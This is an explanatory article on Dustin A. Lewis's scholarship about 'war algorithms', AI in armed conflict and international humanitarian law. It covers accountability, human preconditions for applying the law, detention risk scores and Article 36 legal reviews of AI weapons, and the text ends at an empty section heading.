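# Dustin A. Lewis on war algorithms, AI and international humanitarian law

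## Who Dustin Lewis is and what he means by a war algorithm

Dustin A. Lewis is an international law researcher who studies how the law of war applies to artificial intelligence and other software. He is research director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (HLS PILAC). In *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016), Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh introduced the term "war algorithm" for software that could operate in an armed conflict, whether or not it is part of a weapon. They proposed the term as a way of asking who should be held accountable for such software.

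### Career and writings

Lewis studied history at Harvard College and then took a master's degree in human rights and criminal justice law at Utrecht University. *Dustin A. Lewis*, a profile from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists earlier posts in chambers at the International Criminal Court (ICC) and as a project manager and technical lead at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Lewis is also an associate senior researcher at SIPRI. He held that post by July 2022, according to *Mr. Dustin A. Lewis*, a biography from the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law.

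The Swiss foreign ministry provided HLS PILAC's seed money. According to *About PILAC*, the program does no advocacy and takes no institutional positions. Lewis's writing is consistent with that. He qualifies many of his central claims with "arguably", and his papers tend to end with questions for governments to answer.

In 2018 a philanthropic fund, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, gave $280,000 for two years of work by Modirzadeh and Lewis. Tim Hwang, in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War*, described two strands: a comparison of how different countries design and deploy war algorithms, and a study of how to test such software against international law. Lewis's writings on AI in war include:

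- August and September 2016: *War-Algorithm Accountability*, followed by Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh's *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War* (2016), a short version for the legal blog Lawfare.
- April 2020: a post on the blog Opinio Juris about AI in detention, humanitarian services, maritime systems and legal advice, four uses that Lewis thought lawyers were neglecting.
- 2020: Lewis's *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (2020).
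- January 2025: *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), by Lewis and Hannah Sweeney, on the mental work that IHL expects of humans.
- July 2026: *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (2026), by Lewis and Taha Wiheba, on whether governments may lean on AI when they plan relief or hand out aid.

He has also written on war crimes involving autonomous weapons and on the preconditions for respecting international law when armed forces use AI.

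Much of his work is briefing officials. In February 2025 he and Modirzadeh taught more than 90 diplomats about the law on AI in war at a workshop in New York, according to Harvard Law School. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he took part in a Red Cross meeting in Kyiv on checking the legality of weapons that many scattered developers build and modify. Lewis is a lawyer, and he and Sweeney state that they are "by no means experts" in AI science or robotics.

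### The law he works with

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war fight, whom they may detain and how they treat people in their power. A separate body of law governs whether a state has the right to go to war at all. IHL comes from treaties (above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977), custom (general practice that states accept as binding) and general principles of law.

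Lawyers divide armed conflicts into international ones, between states, and non-international ones, between states and organised armed groups or among such groups. The distinction matters because some treaties apply to only one kind. Additional Protocol I, which has the most detailed rules on attacks, applies to international conflicts, though much of its content also applies to non-international ones as customary law.

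IHL bans a few weapons outright, among them poison, chemical weapons and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot find in the body. For everything else the lawfulness of an attack depends on how a party uses the weapon, and three rules do most of the work:

- Distinction: parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.
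- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, whatever happened afterwards.
- Precautions: parties must take constant care to spare civilians. In practice that means verifying targets, choosing means that reduce harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

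No rule of IHL mentions AI, as Lewis and Sweeney point out, so lawyers must apply these general rules to it. That is sometimes difficult because the rules require judgement. A party must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and must decide what counts as "excessive". In 2016 HLS PILAC left open whether software could ever make such evaluations. AI has become far more capable since then, but that alone does not answer the question, because people also disagree about whose judgement the law requires.

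Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian action, confirms that this holds when the act involves AI. The analysis has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose an army's software marks a bus depot as an arms store, a commander approves a strike, and the strike kills forty civilians.

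1. Attribution. Is the conduct that of the state? Here it plainly is, since the armed forces are an organ of the state and the commander acted for them.
2. Breach. Did the conduct fall short of an obligation? The software's mistake does not prove a breach by itself. If the commander skipped a check that was feasible, the state has probably breached the duty to take precautions.
3. Circumstances precluding wrongfulness. International law accepts a short list of excuses. One is force majeure, an irresistible event that makes compliance impossible. A software error that the army could have caught would hardly qualify.
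4. Consequences. The state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, offer assurances that it will not happen again if circumstances so require, and make full reparation for the injury.

Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish. The ICC can try only natural persons, and only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Only war crimes require a link to an armed conflict by definition. A prosecutor under the ICC Statute must show that the court has jurisdiction and that the accused either carried out the conduct or is responsible for it through a recognised mode of responsibility, such as aiding the crime or failing as a commander to prevent it. The prosecutor must also prove the material elements (the prohibited conduct) and the mental elements (as a rule, intent and knowledge), and the court must find no ground for excluding responsibility.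 The court can then impose penalties, subject to appeal. The commander in the example sincerely believed that the depot held arms and did not intend to attack civilians, so the state may owe reparation for the forty deaths even though nobody has committed a war crime.

### The three conditions

Lewis and colleagues define a war algorithm as "any algorithm" that is expressed "in computer code", takes effect "through a constructed system", and is "capable of operating in relation to armed conflict". Lewis told the online magazine Inverse, for its article *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, that the phrase is not a legal or technical term of art. No rule permits or forbids anything because it is a war algorithm. Lewis and colleagues use the label for technology they want people to scrutinise and consider regulating.

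An algorithm is a series of steps that turns inputs into a result, and people can carry one out by hand. A war algorithm must be written in code, but it can be a very simple program or a system that learns from data. Blum and colleagues worried most about learning systems, because people may be unable to predict their outputs or trace them afterwards. They warned that such software strains the ideas on which legal responsibility rests, including attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability.

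The constructed system is the built thing through which the code acts on the world. HLS PILAC gives stationary turrets, missile systems and crewed or uncrewed vehicles as examples. In *War algorithms and international law*, an interview with PHAP, a professional association for humanitarian workers, Lewis explained that the phrase avoids arguments about what is a robot.

This condition leaves unclear whether software that only advises an officer counts. The definition does not mention autonomy, but Lewis and his colleagues describe their underlying concern as a system's ability to help make and carry out a choice "without further human intervention". Lewis told Inverse that the platform must gather information and help make a choice that is "at least partly algorithmically derived". The words "help" and "partly" favour the wider reading, in which advice is enough. That reading also suits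 the group's aim of covering functions such as logistics, where a human often signs off on the result.

The last condition concerns what the algorithm can do, so it need not have been used in a war. Lewis told Inverse that it must be able to operate in armed conflict "even if that's not its design". The reason is that most of the technology is dual-use, meaning that the same code serves civilian and military ends. The purpose need not be hostile either. Lewis told PHAP that humanitarian work such as remote surgery and the allocation of food, water and shelter might come to depend on war algorithms.

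### Five cases

The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, is a clear example of a war algorithm in use. Code processes the sensor data, the gun carries out the result, and the system is built for war. It detects an incoming missile and fires at it automatically. Christopher Ford of the US Naval War College told Inverse that it could engage four or five missiles in half a second, with no operator looking at each target.

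A logistics scheduler also qualifies as a war algorithm, although it harms nobody. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States used one called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to arrange the transport of supplies and personnel. Such a program meets the second condition on any reading if it dispatches the trucks itself, but only on the wider reading if it produces a plan for an officer to approve.

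The same doubt applies to a detention risk score, a number that estimates how dangerous a prisoner would be if released. Lewis and Sweeney mention speculation that the Chinese and American militaries are each developing such tools, modelled on those used in criminal courts. An official makes the final decision, but one with two hundred files and an hour to read them may do little more than follow the score. A definition that excluded the score because a human signed the order would miss a use that the authors plainly had in mind. They name the guarding and transport of detainees among the functions they want to cover.

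A targeting rule on paper, such as "fire on any vehicle that passes the checkpoint without stopping", is an algorithm of sorts, and soldiers could apply it mechanically. It is not a war algorithm, however, because it isn't written in code and no built system carries it out. The same rule would qualify if it were programmed into an automated gun. IHL governs the shooting in both cases, and the rule is just as dangerous to civilians on paper, so whether a rule meets the definition depends on its medium and indicates little about the gravity of the decision.

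A civilian navigation app is the hardest case for the concept's usefulness. It is code, it runs on a phone, and a militia could use it to plan an ambush. Because the definition uses the word "capable", the app counts as a war algorithm even when a commuter uses it in a country at peace. This does not make the commuter subject to IHL, which governs conduct connected with an armed conflict. Ford made a related complaint to Inverse, saying that militaries have used algorithms for decades without trouble and that the serious questions begin with machine learning.

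Lewis and his co-authors can fairly answer that they wanted to survey a wide field first and choose what to regulate afterwards. But their definition is not enough to make that choice. A regulator would need a further test, such as what the software does in the conflict and how heavily people rely on it. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016), in a Lawfare review also titled *War-Algorithm Accountability*, counted the report's reach beyond weapons among its merits and called it "an important, original intervention". He expected to disagree with Lewis and his co-authors about how ideas of accountability bridge the gap between humans and machines, but held back a detailed critique.

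### Autonomous weapons and AI

In 2016, discussion of the subject centred on the "autonomous weapon system", a term that still has no agreed legal definition. HLS PILAC found the term used for anything from an automated part of an existing weapon to a platform that senses, learns and attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) uses a common description of it, as a system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That describes a whole weapon, whereas a war algorithm is a component found in modern autonomous weapons and in many things that are not weapons. A pressure-plate landmine arguably fits the common description, because no human selects its victim, but it has no war algorithm because it contains no code.

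In recent wars, militaries have used AI for many tasks that don't require it to fire a weapon. In the war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that autonomous weapons are old and that the urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more military settings.

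"War algorithm" is also wider than "AI", since a dozen lines of if-then rules can meet all three conditions without anyone calling them intelligent. No treaty on armed conflict defines AI, so Lewis has supplied his own definitions. In his work on preconditions he assumed a broad one, which he said was a non-scientist's understanding. He described AI science as trying to understand intelligent behaviour in computational terms. Researchers identify cognitive structures and processes, design ways to represent and reason with them, and build models, algorithms or systems that embody the result. The methods may rest on logic, on probability, or on statistics and data, so the definition covers both the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s and today's language models. Lewis and Sweeney later shortened this to the simulation of natural intelligence through constructed systems or other machines,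 where natural intelligence means the cognitive and neural capacities of humans.

Lewis's recent titles use "AI" where the earlier ones had "war algorithms". Other writers still use the older term, for instance in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), an article on what reviewers of AI can learn from reviews of cyber weapons. The older term still has a practical advantage, because it lets people examine a case without first settling whether the technology is AI. For example, Israeli authorities reportedly filtered Palestinians' social-media posts by algorithm to find people who might commit attacks, and made more than 200 arrests. Lewis noted that it was unclear whether the technology amounted to AI.

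## Who answers for a war algorithm, and what humans must be able to do

In its 2016 report, HLS PILAC describes accountability as a "duty to account … for the exercise of power", meaning power over the design, development or use of a war algorithm. This duty covers more than liability after something has gone wrong. Those who hold such power include armed forces, programmers, lawyers, politicians and members of armed groups.

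Lewis and his co-authors adapted their framework from a committee of the International Law Association, which had studied how to hold international organisations to account. It has three axes:

- State responsibility for breaches of international law that involve a war algorithm.
- Individual criminal responsibility for international crimes that involve one.
- Scrutiny governance: whether those who design, develop or use a war algorithm face monitoring, oversight or regulation, even if no court ever finds anyone liable. Examples are independent monitoring, codes of conduct, self-regulation by developers and software built so that auditors can check it.

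HLS PILAC considers state and individual responsibility vital but doubts that they are enough, because both are rare in practice. For states, the main problem is enforcement. In December 2015 the parties to the Geneva Conventions failed to agree on a new forum for compliance with IHL, and HLS PILAC took this as a sign that governments were unwilling to accept more scrutiny of their conduct.

Holding individuals responsible also raises a conceptual problem. The Nuremberg tribunal held that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". That principle is hard to apply when many people and a learning system each contribute part of a decision. M.C. Elish, a researcher cited in the report, warned of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

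Self-learning systems make both kinds of responsibility harder to establish. Suppose a drone's targeting software retrains itself every night on new footage, and one morning it marks a school bus as a troop carrier. Nobody could have predicted that error, and the officer on duty had four seconds to stop the strike, so foreseeability and control are both weak. By the time investigators arrive, the software has retrained again, so they cannot reconstruct what it did and may struggle to attribute the deaths to anyone's conduct. Storing a copy of each version would solve part of the problem, which is why the authors count auditable design as a route to accountability.

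### The preconditions

In two later chapters, Lewis asked what must be in place for international law to work at all. *Preconditions for Applying International Law to Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (2021) dealt with software that runs on instructions people give it in advance, with little or no human interaction during the operation. He asked whether people can foresee what such software will do, manage it while it runs and assess it afterwards. In a 2022 chapter on "responsible AI", he applied the same scheme to AI in armed conflict.

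Both chapters list eight preconditions for people who act on behalf of a state or an international organisation. Lewis calls each use of a tool an "employment".

1. Humans exercise and implement international law for the state or organisation.
2. They sufficiently understand how the tool performs and what effects it has, in the specific circumstances and within the "socio-technical system", meaning the arrangement of people and technology through which they use it.
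3. They work out which law applies.
4. They assess beforehand whether the employment would be lawful. Only an employment that passes may begin, and only on the conditions under which it passed.
5. They impose the limits or prohibitions that the law requires, before and during the employment, and revise them if circumstances materially change.
6. They assess afterwards whether the employment complied with the law. This means establishing who did what and whether the system performed as expected.
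7. If they suspect a violation, they assess whether one occurred and whether the state or organisation is responsible.
8. If it is responsible, they help to give effect to that responsibility, for example by ending the conduct or making reparation.

Six requirements apply to outsiders, such as another government's legal advisers or the judges of an international court. Humans must again be the ones who apply the law. They must be able to discover that the algorithm was used, attribute its use to a state or organisation, identify the applicable law, assess possible violations and help give effect to responsibility. They may do so through a lawsuit or a confidential diplomatic exchange.

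The five preconditions for the ICC follow the stages of a prosecution. Human prosecutors, defence counsel and judges must apply the law, find conduct they can attribute to a natural person, determine whether the court has jurisdiction, adjudicate the alleged crime and ensure that anyone found guilty is punished.

The two chapters give nearly the same lists but differ in scope. The cyber chapter covers any use that international law governs, including use outside war, whereas the later chapter covers only armed conflict but a wider range of technology. Lewis called the goal "satisfactory application" of international law in 2021 and respect for international law in 2022. He defines the two almost identically, as applying a binding rule in a way that fits the rule's purpose, helps people to observe it and makes responsibility possible if they break it.

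In 2021 Lewis wrote that conduct "arguably must be" open to discovery and attribution by outsiders. In 2022 he mostly dropped "arguably" from those sentences, though he kept it for the claim that humans are the law's agents. He also added a discussion of military secrecy and a suggestion that anyone who defines "responsible AI" for war should take the preconditions into account. The term has no settled meaning in international law.

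### The argument behind them

The reasoning common to both chapters runs as follows:

- Existing international law presupposes that humans exercise and implement it.
- Respect for the law includes making it possible to establish responsibility for violations, as well as obeying the rules.
- Humans can do neither unless they can understand an employment, attribute it to someone and assess it.
- An employment therefore arguably has to be open to human understanding, attribution and assessment.

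Lewis writes that, if the premises are valid, the absence of a precondition "may be preclusive of" something integral to respect for the law. A missing precondition is therefore a reason to doubt that a state respected the law, but it does not by itself prove a violation.

Lewis writes that people may need to monitor, suspend or cancel the use of a system only "to the extent, if any," that the applicable law requires. He does not insist on constant supervision, which would have ruled out the cyber tools he was writing about.

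Lewis writes that making responsibility possible may be an integral part of respecting the law or a corollary of it, and he leaves the choice open. If it is integral, an army that uses a system whose errors can't be traced fails to respect the law even when every strike is lawful, whereas on the other reading it fails only when something goes wrong and nobody can trace the cause. The stricter reading would justify refusing a system before it has harmed anyone, but it needs more legal support, because IHL mostly regulates what parties do and seldom how easily others can investigate them.

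### A tool that recommends whom to detain

Detention is a good test of the preconditions because the legal standard requires a judgement about a particular person. In *Why Detention, Humanitarian Services, Maritime Systems, and Legal Advice Merit Greater Attention*, Lewis (2020) warned that turning such judgements into probabilities would be difficult.

Suppose an army occupies a region of 100,000 people. Its software uses phone records to score each resident from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of joining an attack, and it recommends interning everyone above 80, including a shopkeeper who scores 87.

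1. Human agents. An officer must decide whether to intern the shopkeeper. If soldiers simply arrest everyone on the list, no human has applied the law to him.
2. Understanding. Suppose that 100 residents are planning attacks, and that the software flags 90 of them along with 1% of everybody else. It then flags 90 attackers and 999 harmless people, so about 92% of those on the list are harmless. An officer who has heard only that the tool is "99% accurate" does not understand it. The officer also needs to know that the score depends on phone contacts, because a shopkeeper's customers call him whatever their politics.
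3. Applicable law. In occupied territory the army may intern a civilian only for "imperative reasons of security". For a protected civilian on a state's own territory in an international conflict, the test is whether its security makes internment "absolutely necessary". The rules for non-international conflicts are less clear, and Lewis feared that armed forces would fill the space with questionable methods from domestic criminal justice. The software would matter less for captured combatants. As the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Detention* explains, a party may generally hold them until active hostilities end because of their status, without assessing the danger that each one poses.
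4. Assessment beforehand. Lawyers must ask whether the score is evidence of an imperative security reason or only of a resemblance to past suspects. They might approve the tool for deciding which files investigators read first and refuse to let it generate arrest lists.
5. Limits. The army could require evidence about the individual that does not come from the score. It should also suspend the tool if, say, a mass displacement changes whom people call.
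6. Assessment afterwards. Someone must be able to recover the score, the data, the version of the software and what the officer read. A court or administrative board has to review the internment of civilians in international conflicts, according to the Lieber Institute, and it could use the same records.
7. Responsibility. Suppose the review shows that the officer approved the internment in twenty seconds without opening the file. The officer acted for the state, so attribution is simple. The state has probably breached its obligation as well, since nobody considered whether the security reasons were imperative.
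8. Consequences. The state should release the shopkeeper, compensate him and change the procedure. It must also find the other people whom it interned on the same basis, which it cannot do if it kept no record of how officers used the scores.

Most of these steps would be just as necessary if an informer had supplied the list. The software increases the scale, since one faulty assumption about phone contacts can put hundreds of people in a camp, and it makes the source harder to question.

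### Delegation, understanding and secrecy

Lewis cites two governments for the premise that humans are the law's agents. Switzerland argued in 2016 that the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Protocols were "undoubtedly conceived" with states and individual humans as agents. The US Defense Department writes in its law of war manual that "it is persons who must comply". Lewis goes further by formulating a precondition that bars states from handing even part of the exercise of the law to artificial agents.

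Neither government's statement establishes such a ban. The drafters of 1949 assumed that humans would apply the rules because nothing else could, but that assumption is weaker than a prohibition. The American statement places the duty on persons but leaves open which tools they may use to fulfil it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues more directly in *Outsourcing humanity* (2025), a post about detention, that humans must make legal determinations because the law places its obligations on humans and on the states or armed groups they represent.

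Even so, someone who bears a duty can often use a machine to carry it out. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun answers for what it hits, even though no sailor picks each target. The premise is therefore good support for the claim that a human must always answer for a decision, but weaker support for the claim that a human must make every evaluation that goes into the decision.

Lewis concludes in both chapters that humans are "at least primary" legal agents, which leaves open whether they are the only ones. Lewis and Wiheba accept that a person may rely on AI for some of the mental work that IHL requires, provided that the person exercises "sufficient cognitive agency". The person must know what the obligation is, undertake in good faith to fulfil it, evaluate the relevant information and take responsibility for the decision. An officer who treats the software's recommendation as the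 legal judgement itself does not meet this standard.

Much depends on what counts as "sufficient", both in that phrase and in the precondition about understanding. Lewis says the understanding must cover what the system depends on, the circumstances of use and how these interact. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin cites an experiment that shows why dependencies matter. An algorithm trained to distinguish wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow in the background. Users who knew only its score on such photographs could not have foreseen its mistakes on photographs taken in summer.

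But Lewis sets no threshold, and other standards are no more exact. Under a political declaration on military AI, commanders should "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as a conscious decision made for the specific context and informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target, the environment and IHL.

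One workable reading is that the threshold depends on the legal question. The officer in the detention example would need to know enough to judge whether a score of 87 is relevant to imperative security reasons, but would not need to follow every calculation. An officer using a program that schedules trucks could know less. But a hurried commander can call almost any briefing sufficient, so a government that adopted this reading would need to set minimums for each use, such as a measured rate of false alarms in local conditions.

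Outsiders have a harder task because of what Lewis describes as a possible "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technology that is already opaque. Armed forces rarely disclose how they configure their sensors, data and algorithms, or what they use as a proxy for a legal criterion such as "imperative reasons of security". At most, they tend to say in general terms that they obey the rules.

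How much this matters depends on the rule. Outsiders can often establish that a missile hit a market and whose missile it was. Boutin adds that state responsibility does not generally require proof of intent or fault. Proportionality, however, depends on what the attacker expected, and the armed forces usually hold the evidence of that. Detention may be easier to examine than targeting, because the detainee is alive and can contest the decision, and a review board can ask for the file.

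Ashley Deeks, in the same book as Lewis's cyber chapter, suggests two ways to reduce the problem of secrecy. Close allies might share details of their autonomous systems to identify legal problems, and technology companies can sometimes trace cyber operations with their own tools. Both could help, although allies and contractors have their own reasons to keep quiet. Lewis's lists contain no duty to disclose anything to outsiders. His preconditions for outsiders describe what effective scrutiny would need, but without such a duty, a secretive state can leave them unmet with few legal consequences.

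### Is there a responsibility gap?

Scholars disagree about whether military AI can cause unlawful harm for which nobody is responsible. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, see a growing "accountability chasm" in criminal law. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel's armed forces used in Gaza to help select targets. A human formally approves each recommendation, but time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine) can make the approval superficial. That makes it hard to prove that anyone had the state of mind a war crime requires.

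They want courts to adapt the existing law. A commander would be responsible for an AI system, treated as a "digital subordinate", and developers and procurement officers would also count as commanders. They also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. The idea of a digital subordinate fits poorly with Lewis's view that the law's agents are human. Command responsibility normally concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and software cannot form the intent to commit one. Accessory liability looks more promising because it starts from what a person knew and did.

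*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, gives a different account of the gap. It rejects comparing human errors with machine errors because a mistaken strike is likely to result from a series of linked errors by both. It therefore argues that accountability should extend to the whole socio-technical system. This agrees with Lewis's demand that people understand more than the tool alone, but it is hard to apply in a criminal court, which has to convict people one at a time.

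Boutin denies that there is a responsibility gap for states. Boutin argues that attribution requires human conduct, which an operator with no real influence over the outcome may not supply, but the people who decided to adopt or deploy the system do. A state could not escape responsibility for the shopkeeper's internment by pointing out that the officer had no time to think, because other officials chose the tool and designed the procedure. Some scholars think it is unnecessary even to trace the act to such decisions, since everything the armed forces do in their official capacity is attributable to the state.

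Boutin also considers a future AI that acts beyond human control. Lawyers could treat it as an agent of the state, but Boutin prefers to preserve the human role, a position close to Lewis's. Responsibility can also arise before any harm occurs. A state fails in its duty of diligence if it keeps developing a system after learning that the system cannot comply with IHL, and wilful blindness about a system it buys is no excuse. A state that does not meet Lewis's precondition on understanding may therefore be more likely to be held responsible.

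Scharf and Bazzy mainly ask whom a court can punish, while Boutin mainly asks whether a state is responsible. Boutin is more convincing on attribution, but attribution is only one element of responsibility. If an army tests its software properly, its officers check the target with care and civilians still die because of an unforeseeable error, there may be no breach and so no duty to make reparation. Boutin suggests that states debate strict liability for such cases, meaning liability for harm caused by a dangerous activity even when those who carry it out take care. Scharf and Bazzy reject it as the solution for criminal law, where it would mean convicting people who were not at fault.

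Armed groups complicate attribution further. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane compares two tests for holding a state responsible for a group it supports. The International Court of Justice requires effective control, which means the state directed or enforced the violations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, such as a role in organising or planning the group's military actions. Opaque software makes the stricter test very hard to meet, and Zigane considers overall control better suited to AI.

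The core obligations of IHL are owed to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaching them. But Zigane finds that governments are still reluctant to restrict AI weapons or military assistance, partly because of alliances and the arms trade. The enforcement problem that Lewis and his co-authors identified in 2016 therefore persists even where it is legally clear which state is responsible.

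## Reviewing AI weapons before use: the sixteen elements

The legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I takes place before a state uses a new weapon, whereas state and individual responsibility arise after a breach. In a March 2019 post for the ICRC's law blog, Lewis listed sixteen matters that reviewers might examine when a weapon involves AI.

### What Article 36 requires

A party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The review covers every rule of international law that applies to that state. It considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse. Buchan explains that reviewers first look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, then turn to general rules such as distinction. They can also approve a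 weapon with conditions, for example by allowing an autonomous incendiary weapon to be used against buildings and empty vehicles but not against people.

A "means of warfare" can be equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan therefore thinks states must review target-selection systems such as Lavender and Gospel, even though humans make the final decision. Article 36 does not require states to review software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. It probably doesn't require them to review a detention risk score either, so it covers only some of what Lewis calls war algorithms.

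More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that even states outside the Protocol must review weapons before fielding them, because every state has a duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL. That duty is narrower than Article 36, because it concerns only IHL and does not require a review at the study stage.

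Another government or a court may find a weapon unlawful even after a state's own review has approved it. Lewis cites the rapporteur of the committee that drafted the provision, who said that a state's determination does not bind others internationally. If the rapporteur was right, Lewis suggests, the duty amounts to an expectation that states will examine a weapon's legality carefully before they develop or adopt it.

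### Disagreement about the rules

Reviewers also need to know which rules to test a weapon against, and Lewis gave three examples of disagreement among states.

Under the Protocol, civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The US Defense Department accepts the general principle but says the Protocol's wording does not fully match customary law. Reviewers in two countries could therefore test the same recognition software against different sets of lawful targets.

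States also differ on whether a review must consider human rights law, which generally permits much less death and destruction than IHL. In 2019 the United Kingdom was apparently still considering the question. Buchan thinks a review must do so, because Article 36 refers to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state. An army might, for example, use AI to watch a whole city for threats. IHL permits it to gather information, but the residents may have a right to privacy, and European states may have to satisfy the European Court of Human Rights' eight-part test for mass surveillance.

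Lewis's last example was the dispute over whether AI in weapons needs a new rule. According to Buchan, if states adopted one, those bound by it would have to review their existing weapons again. Lewis concluded that these disagreements prevent a complete, agreed set of rules for reviewing every weapon, but he still thought it imperative for states to adopt robust reviews.

### The list

Lewis published the sixteen elements as a single list. The four groups below are this text's own arrangement.

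| Group | Element | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and responsibility | Legal agency | Whether humans remain the ones who exercise the law |
| | Attributability | Whether people can attribute the use to a state and to an individual, such as a commander |
| | Human intent and knowledge | Whether humans keep the intent and knowledge that matter for compliance and responsibility |
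| | Value decisions and normative judgments | Whether only humans make the evaluations that IHL requires |
| Understanding and reconstruction | Explainability | Whether people can explain a particular use |
| | Reconstructability | Whether people can piece together what the software did and who set it up |
| | Dependencies | How the parts of the software rely on one another |
| What the code represents | Representations | How the model and its features depict the world |
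| | Proxies | Whether parts of the software may stand in for legal characteristics |
| | Biases | What biases could arise in the software |
| | Normative inversion | Whether the software treats people as targets by default |
| Safety in operation | Ongoing monitoring | Whether people can feasibly monitor the software during use |
| | Deactivation or additional review | Whether the state can set thresholds for switching the system off or reviewing it again |
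| | Critical safety features | Whether use stops once an essential safety feature has degraded |
| | Improvisation | What limits or bans the state places on improvised behaviour by the system |
| | Predictive maintenance | Whether the state can foresee and prevent failures |

Lewis noted that the elements are not ranked, that some overlap, and that the list is far from exhaustive. He took no position on whether international law already obliges states to consider any of them.

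His wording nevertheless favours certain answers. He writes of the "preservation" of legal agency, the "preclusion" of normative inversion and the "reservation" of value judgments "only to humans". He is neutral on monitoring and maintenance, asking only whether they are feasible.

### Applying the list to a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine's army uses some that strike without human approval in the final stage.

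Suppose an army wants a munition that recognises fighters on video. The enemy often fights without uniforms, so the developers train a model on footage in which annotators labelled each person "fighter" or "civilian". The munition attacks anyone whose fighter score from the model is above 80 out of 100.

A proxy is a feature the software uses in place of a legally significant characteristic. A camera cannot see "direct participation in hostilities", so the model may rely on a long object in someone's hands and a trench nearby. A farmer carrying an irrigation pipe past a trench has both features. Lewis leaves open which proxies reviewers may permit. An enemy uniform is fairly safe because members of the enemy's forces are generally lawful targets, but being an adult man near a trench is not a safe proxy, since it does not make anyone a lawful target.

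The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian (2019) described a related problem in the same blog series. A model needs exact labels, whereas IHL is deliberately vague so that people can use judgement and defend it later. Developers may therefore settle for "illusory precision", making arbitrary choices and then saying the finished system respects the law. In this case the annotators decided what a fighter looks like, and a commander who sees only a score of 84 can't question their decision.

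Normative inversion occurs when software operates as if anyone were a lawful target, which reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian. A munition that spares children and medics but attacks everyone else in its zone would be a clear example. The two labels in the training data could have a similar effect, because the model has to place every unclear figure in one class or the other. Adding a third label, "unclear", and blocking attacks on anyone given it would preserve the presumption better. As with the detention score, the reviewer would also need the rate of false alarms in local conditions.

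Reconstructability means being able to piece together the software's inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs, and establish who adopted them, in each relevant circumstance of use. This must be possible during use as well as afterwards. As a guidepost, Lewis suggests that a court should be able to scrutinise what happened. Reconstructability differs from explainability in the ordinary sense, since a complete log can show that the model scored the farmer at 84 without showing why.

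Reconstructing an attack is especially difficult here because the munition destroys its own computer when it strikes. The launch station can store the model version, the threshold, the search area and the names of those who chose them. The last seconds of video survive only if the munition transmits them, and jamming may prevent that. A reviewer could forbid attacks after the link fails, but the army may want the munition because it can finish an attack without a link.

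Under the safety elements, the munition might also have to abandon an attack if its camera fogs over, and it should not follow someone out of the search area. A sensible reviewer would probably approve it for use against uniformed troops on a front that civilians have left, but not over an inhabited town. Buchan recommends this kind of limited approval. In his example, an armed robotic vehicle identifies combatants accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather but not in rougher conditions, so the reviewer gives commanders a checklist for its use.

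### Standards, secrecy and updates

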